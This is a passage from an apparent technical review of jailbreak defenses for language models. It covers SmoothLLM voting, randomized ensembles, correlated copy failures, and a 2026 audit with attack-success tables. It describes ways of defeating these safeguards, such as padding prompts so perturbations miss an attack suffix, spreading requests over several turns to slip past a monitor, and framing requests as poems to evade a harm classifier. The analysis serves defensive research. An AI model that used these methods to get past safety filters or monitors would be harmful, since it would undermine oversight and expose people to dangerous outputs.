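| PAIR | Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 10% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Small differences in this table mean little. For GCG on GPT-4, for example, Robey and colleagues report 3% for SmoothLLM here and 0% in another table with the same settings. But random variation could not take GCG on Vicuna from 58% to 0%. Either the experiment used a rule other than the printed one, or the ASR column does not measure the responses that the defense returned.

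### Two possible explanations

The return condition may be inverted in the text. If the experiment returned LLM(P) when V = 1 and a refusal from one of the copies when V = 0, an attack would succeed only if all ten copies and the original prompt jailbroke the model.

Alternatively, the experiment may have followed the printed rule but scored the vote, V, instead of the returned response. In standard SmoothLLM both give the same result, because the defense returns a response whose label matches the vote. Robey and colleagues use this in their proof when they replace the output's label with V. In the tilted variant, the response to the original prompt may not match the vote, so a script that recorded V as the outcome would be correct for SmoothLLM but badly wrong for the variant.

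We cannot use the attack figures to distinguish between these explanations. Both predict an ASR close to the average of p¹⁰ over the prompts, because under the inverted condition a prompt that jailbreaks all ten edited copies will nearly always work unedited too.

That shared prediction is a little hard to reconcile with the PAIR results. Requiring ten jailbroken copies instead of six should stop most attacks with a p between 0.6 and 0.9. At p = 0.8, for instance, it cuts the failure rate from 97% to 11%. Yet the ASR fell only from 47% to 43% on Vicuna and did not change on GPT-4. Taken at face value, the Vicuna figures imply that at most about 6% of the prompts had a p in that range. The edits may have either broken a PAIR prompt most of the time or hardly affected it, since a 5% rate of typos might do little to fluent text. The experiment may also have left γ at 1/2, in which case we would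 expect similar ASRs. With 100 requests per figure, the true gap could also be considerably wider than four points.

The results on harmless prompts are more informative. Robey and colleagues report that on the InstructionFollowing benchmark, the variant matched the undefended model at every value of q. Whether a rule can do this depends on the judge that casts the votes:

| Rule and scoring | Judge in the vote | Low ASR? | Harmless prompts answered as well as without a defense? |
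|---|---|---|---|
| As printed, vote scored | Harm classifier | Yes | Yes |
| As printed, vote scored | Refusal detector | Yes | Only if at least one copy is refused |
| Inverted, response scored | Harm classifier | Yes | No, the user gets an answer to a damaged copy |
| Inverted, response scored | Refusal detector | Yes | Yes, if wrong refusals are very rare |

A harm classifier labels harmless answers 0, so V = 0 and the printed rule always returns the answer to the unperturbed copy. A refusal detector labels the same answers 1, so the inverted rule returns that answer too, but only when the model refuses none of the ten copies.

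An exact match at every q fits the printed rule slightly better, because if each copy wrongly refused even 1% of harmless prompts, the inverted rule would block nearly 10% of them. If the printed rule was used, the variant's low ASRs measure a vote that did not affect what the user received, and the true ASRs for Vicuna were at least 58% and 82%.

The released code is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. In it, Robey and colleagues label the response that the defense returns, not the vote, and judge it with a refusal detector. But the code fixes the threshold at 0.5, contains no tilted variant and never sends the model the original prompt. The main script also can't be exactly the one that produced the published tables, because it prints a variable that it never defines and would stop with an error before saving any results.

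Later versions have not cleared this up. Robey repeats the variant in his thesis with the same return condition and numbers. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Robey and colleagues still describe a "small, though non-negligible trade-off" between robustness and ordinary performance and do not mention a variant that removes it. Floyed's independent reimplementation includes only the standard majority rule. The individual responses behind the table would settle which rule the experiment ran, which judge cast the votes and what the table scored.

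Until then, nobody should implement the variant from the text, because it runs the model 11 times per prompt and is no safer than a single run.

### Letting the perturbed copies decide

A sound version of the idea keeps the original prompt out of the vote and makes its answer conditional on the result:

1. Run the model on N perturbed copies and count how many get an answer instead of a refusal.
2. If the share of answers exceeds γ, run the model on the original prompt and return that response.
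3. Otherwise, return a fixed refusal.

To produce a harmful output, an attack must win the vote, with probability D(p), and then jailbreak the bare model, with probability u. The probability of a harmful output is therefore D(p)·u. If the bare model offers no resistance (u = 1), this probability is D(p). Standard SmoothLLM with an accurate judge has the same failure rate, since it returns a jailbroken response whenever the attack wins the vote.

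The original prompt has no weight in the decision, so the bound on w above doesn't apply, and any certificate for the vote applies in full to the defense's output. For example, if an attack provably passes the gate at most 5% of the time, it produces harmful output at most 5% of the time.

The change helps users with harmless prompts because they no longer get answers to perturbed questions. A gate would recover whatever part of SmoothLLM's loss on PIQA came from misreading the perturbed question, but not the part that came from wrong refusals, so the threshold matters as much as before. With the tilted γ of (N − 1)/N, a single refusal blocks the prompt, so the gate turns away far more harmless prompts than a majority gate.

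Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, the two-stage method of Lin and colleagues, already works this way, and it kept nearly all of Vicuna's instruction accuracy. *Defending Against Alignment-breaking Attacks Via Robustly Aligned LLM* describes adding a "robust alignment checking function" to an existing model without retraining it. Such a check could serve as the gate.

The gate must count refusals, because a harm classifier gives the label 0 both to a helpful answer about soup and to a refusal to explain bomb-making. If the edits break an attack completely, every copy gets a refusal and the classifier labels them all 0, just as it would for a harmless prompt. A gate that opened when every label was 0 would let through the most fragile attacks most reliably, which is the flaw in the printed tilted rule. A classifier can still check the response to the original prompt before the user sees it.

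A gate also changes the effect of judge errors. In the earlier example where the judge counted complaints about unrelated words as answers, the attack won the vote 40% of the time, but SmoothLLM gave a harmful output only about 24% of the time because it sometimes returned a complaint. Once a gate opens, the model receives the intact attack, so the rate of harmful outputs is 40% if u = 1.

A gate does better than SmoothLLM when the judge misses some jailbreaks. In the example where the judge missed 20% of harmful responses, SmoothLLM's true rate of harmful output was about 9%. A gate never returns a copy's response, so it produces harmful output only if the attack wins the vote, which has a 1.6% chance of happening.

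### Patches that miss the attack

Random edits can also leave the attack text intact, though swaps almost never do. In the average GCG prompt for Llama 2, the chance that 16 randomly chosen positions all fall in the request is less than one in two million. But a 16-character patch misses the 96-character suffix about 37% of the time. The model then receives the whole suffix, although the copy is not strictly unperturbed because the patch has damaged the request.

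Robey and colleagues include these misses in their formula for patches but do not discuss how they affect the vote. On average, 3.7 copies out of ten keep the whole suffix, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. If the attack always works with an intact suffix and always fails when the patch touches it, a majority vote over ten patched copies fails 12% of the time. One deliberately unperturbed copy among nine that always resist the attack would never win a majority vote. Accidental misses are more dangerous because sometimes six or more copies keep the suffix. If any resisting copy could veto the response, the defense would fail only 0.005% of the time.

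These misses account for part of the weak results for patches in the two-copy experiments. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 52% of prompts without a defense. Both patches miss the suffix 14% of the time, so misses alone would give an ASR of about 7%, but the measured ASR was 11.0%. On Vicuna, the same calculation gives 12%, but the measured ASR was 39.8%. Most of the Vicuna failures must therefore have come from suffixes that still worked after a patch overwrote part of them.

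The Llama 2 figure is also some evidence of how the two-copy experiment treated ties. If it had broken ties at random, the ASR would equal the average single-copy failure rate, and misses alone would bring that rate to about 19%. The measured 11.0% is well below that and fits the published rule, which counts a tie as safe. This inference depends on the attack still working when a patch lands on the request. Overwriting 16 of the request's 72 characters may sometimes stop the attack. If that happened more than two-fifths of the time, the experiment could have broken ties at random.

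An attacker can make patches miss the suffix more often by adding harmless text before it. If the prompt grows to 500 characters and the suffix stays at 96, a patch at q = 10% covers 50 characters and misses the suffix 79% of the time. A ten-copy majority vote would then fail about 96% of the time, provided the longer prompt still jailbreaks the model. Padding does much less against swaps, which redraw about a tenth of the suffix on average regardless of prompt length.

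The operator can reduce the variation by choosing the patches together instead of independently. Ten patches of 17 characters, laid end to end, cover the whole 168-character prompt. Four fall entirely in the request and six touch the suffix. If touching the suffix breaks the attack, the attacker gets only four votes and loses. This arrangement would fail against the padded 500-character prompt, where ten patches laid end to end would leave the suffix intact in eight copies.

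## Drawing one member at random instead of voting

A vote over ten copies runs the model ten times for every prompt. A *randomized ensemble classifier* needs only one run because it draws one member per query, with fixed probabilities. An attack's chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of drawing each member it fools. Each fooled member therefore adds only its own probability to that chance, whereas in a vote it could be outvoted or could tip a close result.

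The attacker may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, and must commit to one input. The best attack therefore fools the set of members with the largest total probability of being drawn. The ensemble's failure rate F is that total probability, averaged over inputs. For a single member, F is the share of inputs on which an attacker can make it fail.

### The case for a draw

Pinot and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a defender who picks an image classifier and an attacker who makes small changes to pictures. The attacker incurs a penalty, either for each picture changed or for the size of the changes. They prove that under these rules no pairing of one fixed classifier with one fixed attack is stable, because once the defender adapts to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best.

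They also prove that a random draw can improve on any fixed classifier. The defender adds a second classifier, the best response to the attack that works best against the first, and draws the first most of the time. In their toy example, an attacker can defeat an ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked inputs, reduces this to seven. With an even draw between two classifiers, the attacker always succeeds on two points and succeeds half the time on nine others, for an average of 6.5.

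In their experiment, the first network was adversarially trained, and the second was trained in the ordinary way on pictures that fooled the first. The system drew the second network 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network alone, and accuracy without an attack fell only from 83% to 80%.

### Why the first measurements were too high

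At each step, the attack in that experiment changed the picture in the direction that most increased the members' average loss, a measure of how wrong their outputs are. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that following this direction can fail to fool any member.

Suppose an attacker can move the input by one unit, and two equally likely members have decision boundaries 0.9 units away in perpendicular directions. Moving straight toward either boundary fools that member, so the ensemble fails half the time. The average of the two directions runs diagonally between them. Moving one unit along it covers only 0.71 units toward each boundary and fools neither member, so an experimenter who tests only this attack records perfect robustness.

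Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works through the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be drawn. It estimates the smallest input change that would fool each member, combines it with the change made so far, and keeps the result if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two labels, they prove that ARC finds a successful change whenever one exists, provided every member classified the original input correctly.

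They then rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' two-network ensembles and tested them with both attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Pictures and network | First network alone | Ensemble, average-loss attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In each row, the ensemble had seemed about 10 to 15 points better than its first member but was 4 or 5 points worse. Restarting the older attack from ten random points did not help, because it still selected for average loss.

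Another of their tests used three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network classified about 87% of pictures correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but none when the attack targeted it. If no change could fool two networks at once, choosing one at random with equal probability would give the right answer about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy was instead 43.4% under the average-loss attack and 14.9% under ARC. Under ARC, an average of about 2.6 of the three networks got each picture wrong. Changes that fooled several networks at once were common, even though attacks aimed at one network rarely transferred to the others.

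### A strong member and an unprotected one

Whether drawing one member at random helps depends on how often a single change to the input can fool several members. For example, an ensemble might have two members, A and B. An attacker can fool A on some inputs and B, which is unprotected, on all of them. The system draws B with probability w ≤ 1/2.

In the shared case, any change that fools A also fools B. The draw always fails on the inputs where A is vulnerable, and fails with probability w on the rest:

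F = F_A + (1 − F_A) · w.

In the separate case, no change fools both. Where A is vulnerable, the attacker has to choose a target and picks A, the more likely draw:

F = F_A · (1 − w) + (1 − F_A) · w.

The table shows the calculated failure rates.

| | B never drawn | B drawn 10% of the time | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerable on 40%, shared | 40% | 46% | 70% |
| A vulnerable on 40%, separate | 40% | 42% | 50% |
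| A vulnerable on 60%, shared | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| A vulnerable on 60%, separate | 60% | 58% | 50% |

In the shared case, any weight on B makes the ensemble worse. In the separate case, B helps on the inputs where A is vulnerable, because the attacker can no longer be sure of success, but it adds a weakness on all other inputs. B improves the ensemble overall only if A is vulnerable on more than half of the inputs.

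### The best probabilities

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn this into a general rule for two members. Let F₁ and F₂ be the members' own failure rates, and let S be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either member but not both with the same change. An even draw beats the better member if and only if

S > |F₁ − F₂|,

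and its failure rate is then (F₁ + F₂ − S)/2. Otherwise, the best policy is to use the better member alone. An uneven split, such as 80–20, is never the only best choice.

The best probability of drawing the weaker member is therefore zero whenever S is no larger than the gap between the two failure rates. Since S cannot exceed the smaller failure rate, a member that fails more than twice as often as its partner never helps. An unprotected member has a failure rate of 1, so it can help only if its partner fails more than half the time.

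This explains the corrected results. Dbouk and Shanbhag treat the second network in Pinot and colleagues' design as unprotected. In the ResNet-20 test, the first network failed on 54.3% of pictures, and the system drew it about 90% of the time. By the formulas above, the ensemble's accuracy had to lie between 41.1% (the shared case) and 46.5% (the separate case). The original 61.1% was therefore impossible, and ARC's 40.7% is close to the shared-case figure.

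For three members, at least one of these ten sets of probabilities is always optimal: one member alone, an even draw between two, an even draw among all three, or one member at 1/2 and the others at 1/4 each. For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag repeatedly attack a set of training examples under the current probabilities, count how often each member fails, and shift probability away from those that fail most. F is a convex function of the probabilities, so this search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally optimal. Its guarantee assumes that the attack always finds the worst change.

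On one five-member ensemble, the search gave the last network a probability of zero and the other four 25% each. This raised accuracy under attack to 48.9%, from 48.1% with an even draw.

For any draw, if the members are ordered from the lowest failure rate to the highest, F is also at least the smallest of F₁, F₂/2, F₃/3 and so on, and at most the failure rate of the worst member. A majority vote can fail more often than its worst member. Suppose there are three members and three inputs, and an attack can fool a different pair of members on each input. Each member fails on two of the three inputs, and a draw with equal probabilities also fails on two on average, but a majority vote fails on all three.

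In practice, the gains are well short of the limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four ResNet-18 networks in sequence, each on attacks against the ensemble built so far. The networks' individual weaknesses limit how accurate a draw among them can be under ARC, whether the draw is even or optimized. Accuracy under ARC on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.7% for one network to 52.1% for the ensemble, while four networks that each failed as often as the first could in principle have reached 87%. The random draw is still useful because a conventional ensemble that averaged four networks' outputs also scored about 52.1% but needed four times as much computation per picture as the draw.

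*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extends the condition to any number of members. Each input has a gap, which is the total weight of the members that an attacker can fool separately minus the largest total weight of members that one change can fool together. The ensemble's failure rate is the members' weighted average failure rate minus the average gap. The ensemble beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between that weighted average and the best member's failure rate.

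The gap between the failure rate of a single member and that of a random draw can be as large as 1. This happens in an infinite family of linear classifiers where an attacker can fool any one member but no two at once, so each member fails every time alone and a draw over the whole family never fails. The gap is zero when the members' decision boundaries are parallel. The same reasoning suggests that drawing at random among copies of one harm filter with different cutoffs would help little, because a prompt that gets past the strictest copy gets past all of them.

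### Why a vote can do at least as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, when there are only two labels, some weighted vote over the same members is at least as robust as drawing one member at random. If an attack fools members with a combined weight of 0.3, the draw fails 30% of the time. A vote whose threshold is picked at random between 0 and 1 also fails 30% of the time, because the threshold falls below 0.3 that often. The draw's failure rate therefore equals the average failure rate across thresholds, and at least one threshold must do as well as that average.

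In the separate case with A vulnerable on 60% of inputs, if all the inputs are harmful prompts, an even draw fails on 50% of them. A veto never fails, because no attack gets past both members, while a rule that answers if either member complies always fails, because every attack gets past one of them. The draw's failure rate is the average of the rates for those two rules. The theorem's error also includes errors on harmless prompts, so the best threshold overall may be lower than the veto's.

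*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a related method for replacing a random classifier with a fixed one. The method draws the random choices once, in advance, and takes a majority vote over them. The fixed classifier's adversarial loss is closely related to that of the original.

The two-label result does not extend to every task. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct problems with more than two classes where randomization significantly lowers the best achievable risk. But a jailbreak defense usually makes a two-label decision, to answer or refuse. There, the main advantage of drawing one member is that it takes less computation than a vote, which must run every member.

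### From images to language models

Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorems require a fixed, bounded set of allowed attacks, which are classified only by which members they fool. The same argument therefore works for all prompts up to a given length, not just for small changes to a picture. The likely size of S changes, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt has far more chances to find one that fools every member than an attacker who can only adjust pixels slightly.

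In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. Strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that represented ordinary prompts in similar ways, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Similar models are therefore poor candidates for a random draw. But low transfer would not prove that a pair is safe, as ARC's results on the three image networks show.

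The rule for two members also assumes that each member always gives the same output for the same input, but chatbots usually sample their responses. Suppose one attack always jailbreaks model A and never B, and another jailbreaks B half the time and never A. Using B alone fails 50% of the time at worst, and so does an even draw. Drawing A one time in three fails 33% of the time against either attack. An uneven split can therefore be best for language models, and the lower limit on F may also not hold.

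The accuracy figures do not carry over to language models, and neither does ARC in its published form, which relies on gradients and a limit on the size of the change to the input. Direct evidence is limited. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) sent four attack prompts to eight chatbots, removed refusals and toxic answers, and drew one of the remaining responses at random. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0%, compared with up to 37.5% across the chatbots for a single prompt. Without the filter, a random draw would have had an average ASR of 15.6% on the four prompts, so the filter accounts for the remaining drop to 0%. The system also runs all eight models, so it loses the compute savings of running only one.

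*FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) limits computation by using one model and randomly drawing its system prompt and the parameters that control how it samples words for each query. It first measures how often attacks succeed under each candidate setting, then favors the safer ones. The paper reports reductions in ASR from as much as 74% to as little as 0%, and the best results of the defenses compared on three of five models. Some of that gain could come from avoiding unsafe settings, which a fixed choice would also achieve. The benefit of the random draw is the improvement over the best single setting against an attacker who knows the whole pool. That improvement is only an average per attempt, because a user who resubmits a prompt gets a new draw.

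## When copies fail together

For a fixed prompt, the copies fail independently, so the binomial formula D(p) is exact. People often confuse this with what happens across a collection of prompts, where copies tend to fail together because some prompts survive editing far better than others.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make the same distinction for repeated sampling in general. The binomial formula holds exactly when one model answers one yes-or-no question many times under fixed settings. It gives only a rough estimate when p is an accuracy averaged over a whole subject area, because the formula is not linear in p.

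The spread of p determines how strongly copies fail together. Pick a prompt at random and make two copies of it. The correlation between their labels is

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄ · (1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the average of p over the prompts and Var(p) is its variance. If every prompt has the same p, ρ is 0. If every prompt has a p of either 0 or 1, ρ is 1.

### The average of the tail and the tail of the average

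The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of D(p) across prompts, not D(p̄), the value of D at the average p. In the extreme case, 30% of prompts have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. All copies of a given prompt then agree, so the ASR is 30% regardless of the number of copies. With ten copies, D(p̄) = D(0.3) = 4.7%, which greatly underestimates the ASR.

The table gives calculated ASRs for four collections with the same average p of 0.3. A single copy has an ASR of 30% in all of them.

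| How p varies across prompts | Correlation ρ | Majority, N = 10 | Veto, N = 10 | Majority, very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.3 | 0 | 4.7% | 0.0006% | 0% |
| Half 0.05, half 0.55 | 0.30 | 25% | 0.13% | 50% |
| Beta distribution (0.3, 0.7) | 0.50 | 25% | 6.6% | 27% |
| 30% at 1, the rest at 0 | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The beta distribution in the third row is a smooth curve. With these settings, it puts most prompts near 0 or 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same family of curves to model an attacker who tries repeatedly.

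The last column follows because a very large vote fails on every prompt with p above γ and on none with p below it. At exactly p = γ, it approaches a coin toss. Averaging over prompts gives

limit of the ASR = (share of prompts with p > γ) + ½ · (share with p = γ).

The average p constrains this limit only loosely. Under the majority rule, an average of 0.3 is compatible with any limit from 0 to just under 60%. In the second row, a large vote is worse than no vote because it turns a 55% chance of failure into near certainty on half the prompts. Raising γ to 0.6 would lower that row's limit to 0, but no threshold helps against prompts with p = 1.

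Clustered failures help the defender in one way, because the attacker gains less by retrying. In the first row, an attacker who submits a prompt 50 times, against ten fresh copies each time, has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. In the last row, 70% of the prompts never work, however often the attacker submits them.

An operator can find the closest row by recording vote counts on known attacks. If every prompt had p = 0.3, about 85% of ten-copy votes would have at least two labels on each side, compared with none in the all-or-nothing case. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortfall of such splits a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of dependence, after allowing for differences in difficulty. The counts are less useful for judging a single incoming prompt, because a harmless question normally gets ten answers out of ten, and so does a jailbreak that survives every edit.

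### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is right with the same probability above 1/2, the majority of an odd-sized jury becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. In a jailbreak defense, the copies are the jurors and a copy is right when it stays safe under attack, so the theorem requires the probability p that an attack succeeds against a copy to be below 1/2.

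The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real juries rarely meet these conditions. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they heard the same witness. Their votes become independent only if we hold all such common causes fixed. But some combinations of causes are misleading, such as when an honest-looking witness lies, and each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right. The entry therefore gives a version of the theorem in which the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence points to the correct verdict, plus half the probability that it is neutral. The limit derived above is the same, with prompts in place of court cases.

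In a smoothing defense, the prompt is the common cause, and the copies' votes are independent by design once the prompt is fixed. The weak premise is competence, which in the encyclopedia's version means that the jurors' chance of being right exceeds 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. This is plausible for courts if nobody selects the cases to mislead the jury. Jailbreakers select prompts to mislead the model, so there is no guarantee even that a larger vote does better than a smaller one.

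Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review several decades of work on dependent voters, and three of the results they describe apply directly:

- Ladha (1993) treated interchangeable voters as independent flips of a coin whose bias is itself random. Copies of a randomly chosen prompt have exactly this structure, with p as the bias.
- Pivato (2017) showed that a large electorate can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows. Here it does not shrink, because any two copies have covariance Var(p) whatever N is.
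- Kaniovski (2010) showed that individual competence and pairwise correlation do not determine how well the majority does.

Two collections of prompts illustrate Kaniovski's point. In the first, half the prompts have p = 0.12 and half have p = 0.48. In the second, a fifth have p = 0.66 and the rest have p = 0.21. Both collections have an average p of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.15, but as copies are added under the majority rule, the ASR tends to 0 in the first and to 20% in the second.

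The theorem's conclusion can fail even when votes are only weakly correlated. In a model by Boland and colleagues (1989), each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into covariances and correlation coefficients. If the leader and the voters are each right 70% of the time, and voters copy with probability r, the correlation between voters is r². Once r passes 0.29, the majority in a large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, even though the correlation is only 0.08. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out that if everyone relies on a single signal, the majority is right exactly as often as that signal, however many people vote.

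### What the PAIR results suggest about p

Robey and colleagues' PAIR results allow a rough estimate of how p varies. On Vicuna, the ASR was 47% under the majority rule and 43% for the tilted variant. The estimate assumes that the 43% counts prompts for which all ten copies were jailbroken, as both explanations of the variant's results imply.

If every prompt had the same p, a majority ASR of 47% would imply a p of about 0.54, and all ten copies would be jailbroken only 0.2% of the time, not the observed 43%. The other models show the same mismatch. The ASR was 25% under both rules on GPT-4 and fell only from 12% to 10% on GPT-3.5, but with a common p, all ten copies would be jailbroken less than 0.1% of the time on each model.

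The Vicuna figures also bound the spread of p across prompts. Only four percentage points of the ASR came from votes with six to nine jailbroken copies. A prompt with p between 0.5 and 0.9 produces such a vote at least 37% of the time, so these prompts made up at most 11% of the collection. At least 41% of the prompts must have had a p of 0.9 or more. For the remaining prompts, p is harder to estimate, because a majority vote stops nearly all attacks whether p is 0 or 0.3. Most of them had a p below 0.5, but not necessarily close to 0.

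Given these numbers, running more copies under the majority rule could not have lowered the ASR below about 43% and might have raised it to as much as 54%.

These bounds are approximate because each figure comes from only 100 requests, and they do not hold if the experiment left γ at 1/2. Per-prompt results would be better evidence.

### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested 100 fluent jailbreaks on six open-weight models as part of such an audit, which produced 13,800 records. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters and ran on a local workstation, without the moderation that commercial services add. For each defense, they wrote down the assumption it relies on and predicted what the data would look like if fluent attacks violated that assumption. They fixed these predictions before inspecting the results.

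About 4,200 of the records concern defenses that combine several versions of a prompt. One of them, Self-Denoised Smoothing, hides 30% of the tokens at random, has the same model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven results. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
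| DeepSeek-r1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 |

Erase-and-Check gave the clearest sign that copies fail together. Pratap and colleagues erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average. The ASR was 13.16% at all three depths. The erased versions were all safe in 84.28% of the 1,800 records and all unsafe in the other 15.72%. If each record had just two versions that failed independently at that rate, about 26% of the records would have contained both safe and unsafe versions.

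The theory predicts this result for a role-play prompt, because cutting the end leaves the opening that sets up the role. The result probably overstates how closely randomly edited copies would agree, since the shortened versions all share the same opening. But SemanticSmooth rewrites each copy separately, and its votes also tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken.

Some of the Erase-and-Check results are hard to explain. The published defense can only block prompts, so it should never raise the ASR, yet DeepSeek-r1 went from 0 to 11 successes in 100. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. In the audit, 91 of the 283 records where every version was unsafe were missed jailbreaks. If "unsafe" means the filter flagged the version, a veto would have rejected all 283. Either the label means something else or the implementation differs from the published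 method. The flat ASR is therefore weaker evidence than its precision suggests.

The same caution applies to SmoothLLM's rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03 before correcting for the number of comparisons. The 14-point rise is also only slightly larger than the 11-point difference on DeepSeek-r1, which Erase-and-Check should not have been able to cause.

If the rise is real, the character swaps must have made some prompts more effective, because voting alone cannot explain it. A ten-copy majority multiplies a prompt's chance of success by at most 1.23, which would raise a 24% success rate to about 30%. Pratap and colleagues predict that heavier edits would widen the gap on models already close to complying, but they did not test this.

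Self-Denoised Smoothing lowered the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, a drop that remained statistically significant after correction for 30 comparisons. On Phi-4, the other vulnerable model, the rate rose from 24% to 36%, which could be chance. These figures exclude the 43 of 600 runs that ended in errors. Pratap and colleagues argue that a model asked to restore a masked role-play tends to rebuild it, because the visible 70% largely determines the rest. On Granite, however, the masking evidently removed something the attack depended on.

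The other 9,000 defended records cover two defenses that do not combine copies. A perplexity filter, which is meant to flag improbable text, detected nothing in 3,000 records. A monitor reviewed conversations in which the attacker spread a harmful request over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in 12% of those. DeepSeek-r1 had refused all 100 single-turn prompts without a defense, but the multi-turn attacks succeeded against it 75.7% of the time. A model with low p on one kind of attack can therefore have high p on another.

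The attacker in this audit was not adaptive, so an adaptive one should do better. Llama Guard 3 judged whether attacks succeeded, and three people checked a subset of its labels. In Hase and colleagues' test, the same classifier missed about a fifth of successful PAIR attacks, so the true success rates may be higher than reported. The audit did not measure how often the voting defenses refuse harmless prompts.

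### Same model, same judge, same meaning

Granite and Phi-4 account for nearly all the successful single-turn attacks, whichever defense was used, so the most obvious shared cause is the model. If a model still answers a certain kind of role-play prompt after training, it will usually answer ten slightly misspelled versions too.

Using several models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

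n_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ).

By this formula, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Kohli's items included many on which people disagree, so these figures may not carry over to jailbreaks. The same formula gives 1.8 votes for the ten copies in the beta-distribution example above.

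Correlation has a similar effect in image recognition. Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, derive how much a small attack can increase an ensemble's average loss. The increase shrinks as 1/√N when the members' gradients are uncorrelated. If every pair of members has the same correlation ρ, their expression reduces to 1/√n_eff, so the increase stops shrinking once n_eff levels off.

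*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies collections of models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. An attack on one model often fails on another, so an operator who detects an attack can switch models without retraining. The evidence comes mostly from small models such as decision trees, and switching helps only after someone has noticed the attack.

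A shared judge is another common cause. Suppose ten copies each produce a harmful response, a harm classifier misses 20% of such responses, and the defense refuses if the classifier flags any of them. If the misses are independent, all ten responses get past the classifier about once in ten million prompts. If the classifier instead misses every response to 20% of the prompts, perhaps because those prompts ask for the answer as a poem, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Adding copies does not help in that case, but adding a second judge that misses different responses would.

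The third shared cause is the meaning that survives the edits. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in a courtroom usually rely on one shared body of evidence, so their votes are not independent given the truth alone. A larger jury interprets that evidence more reliably but cannot correct for misleading evidence. Similarly, character swaps leave a role-play's meaning almost unchanged, so the model reads the same story in every copy.

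Variation helps if it changes what each copy conveys, so that an attack surviving one kind of alteration fails under another. Even then, the aggregation rule determines how much the defense gains. Suppose 15% of prompts always survive summarizing but never translation, the reverse is true of another 15%, and the rest survive neither. Either alteration alone leaves an ASR of 15%. If each of ten copies gets one of the two at random, the 30% of prompts that survive one alteration succeed on each copy with probability p = 1/2. A majority vote then has an ASR of 11%, only slightly better than one alteration alone, while a veto has an ASR of 0.03%.

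## Stacks of different safeguards

A veto over ten copies adds little protection if they all fail on the same prompts, and stacking different safeguards under a veto has the same problem unless they fail on different prompts.

### When two safeguards fail together

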